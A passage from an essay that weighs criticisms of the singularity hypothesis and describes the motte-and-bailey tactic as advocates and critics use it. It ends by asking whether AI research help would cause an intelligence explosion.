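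Gebru and Torres make two separate criticisms. The first traces a set of overlapping movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, back to the eugenics of the early twentieth century. Using this history to argue against the hypothesis would be another case of the genetic fallacy, but it is relevant to anyone deciding whether to trust the movements with power, because it indicates whose interests they are likely to overlook. The second criticism is that engineers can't properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can specify the conditions in which it has to work. This criticism doesn't depend on the movements' origins, and it bears directly on whether people should build such systems. Bender and Hanna's claim that warnings of doom help companies sell AI is also fair as an account of marketing, but a warning that helps sales can still be correct.

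In *Book Review*, Aaronson (2019) praised Tom Chivers, who wrote a book about people who worry about AI, for taking the trouble to understand complicated arguments and restate them correctly before attacking them. Aaronson thought this approach a little old-fashioned.

### The matching fault in advocates

In 2005 the philosopher Nicholas Shackel described a trick he had found in postmodernist writing and named it after a kind of medieval castle. The *bailey* was pleasant land where people wanted to live, but it was hard to defend. The *motte* was a mound with a tower, cramped and dark but easy to hold. People ran to the tower when attackers came and returned to the land afterwards. In the same way, a writer can make an exciting claim, defend a much more modest one when somebody objects, and then return to the exciting one.

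The core hypothesis is an easy position to retreat to. It includes no date and no claims about death or money, and little that happens in the next decade could refute it. An advocate can tell investors that superintelligence will end poverty and cure ageing, and when an economist or a biologist objects, reply that the singularity is only the claim that better minds will build better minds. The critic then looks as if she has attacked a straw man, although she was responding to the advocate's own claims.

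Retreating to a more modest claim can be honest. When Kurzweil told Science Friday that living forever was "not exactly" what he was saying, he may have been stating his view more carefully. It would be unreasonable to criticize people for giving up a claim they can't defend. The fault lies in returning to the bold claim afterwards. Different people can also hold different claims, and Brienne Yudkowsky can't retreat from a set of claims she never accepted. A useful test is whether an advocate's requests still make sense if only the modest claim is true. Someone who wants money for research into controlling AI can make a case from the core hypothesis and a few premises about goals. Someone who wants the world to put off cutting emissions, because superintelligence will deal with the climate, needs much more than that to be true.

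Critics can also use the motte-and-bailey tactic that Shackel described. They do so when they argue for a safe claim, such as "nobody will upload their brain by 2045", and let readers conclude a more exciting one, such as "the singularity is nonsense".

One version of the most common criticism calls the singularity the rapture of the nerds, a story for rich men who are afraid of dying, and predicts that Kurzweil will be disappointed. This has no bearing on whether machines can speed up the improvement of machines. A stronger critic would start from Vinding's point in *When Machines Improve Machines* that computer programs already do calculations no human could do, and engineers already depend on them to design better computers, yet growth has continued without an abrupt explosion. Superhuman help is therefore not enough to cause one. Anyone who predicts an explosion has to show that AI will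 add research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder, and will keep doing so after the easy gains have gone. METR's twofold speed-up at Anthropic doesn't settle that. If the next few generations of AI each take as long to improve on as the last, despite doing more of the work themselves, the core hypothesis would be seriously weakened, whatever its supporters' motives.
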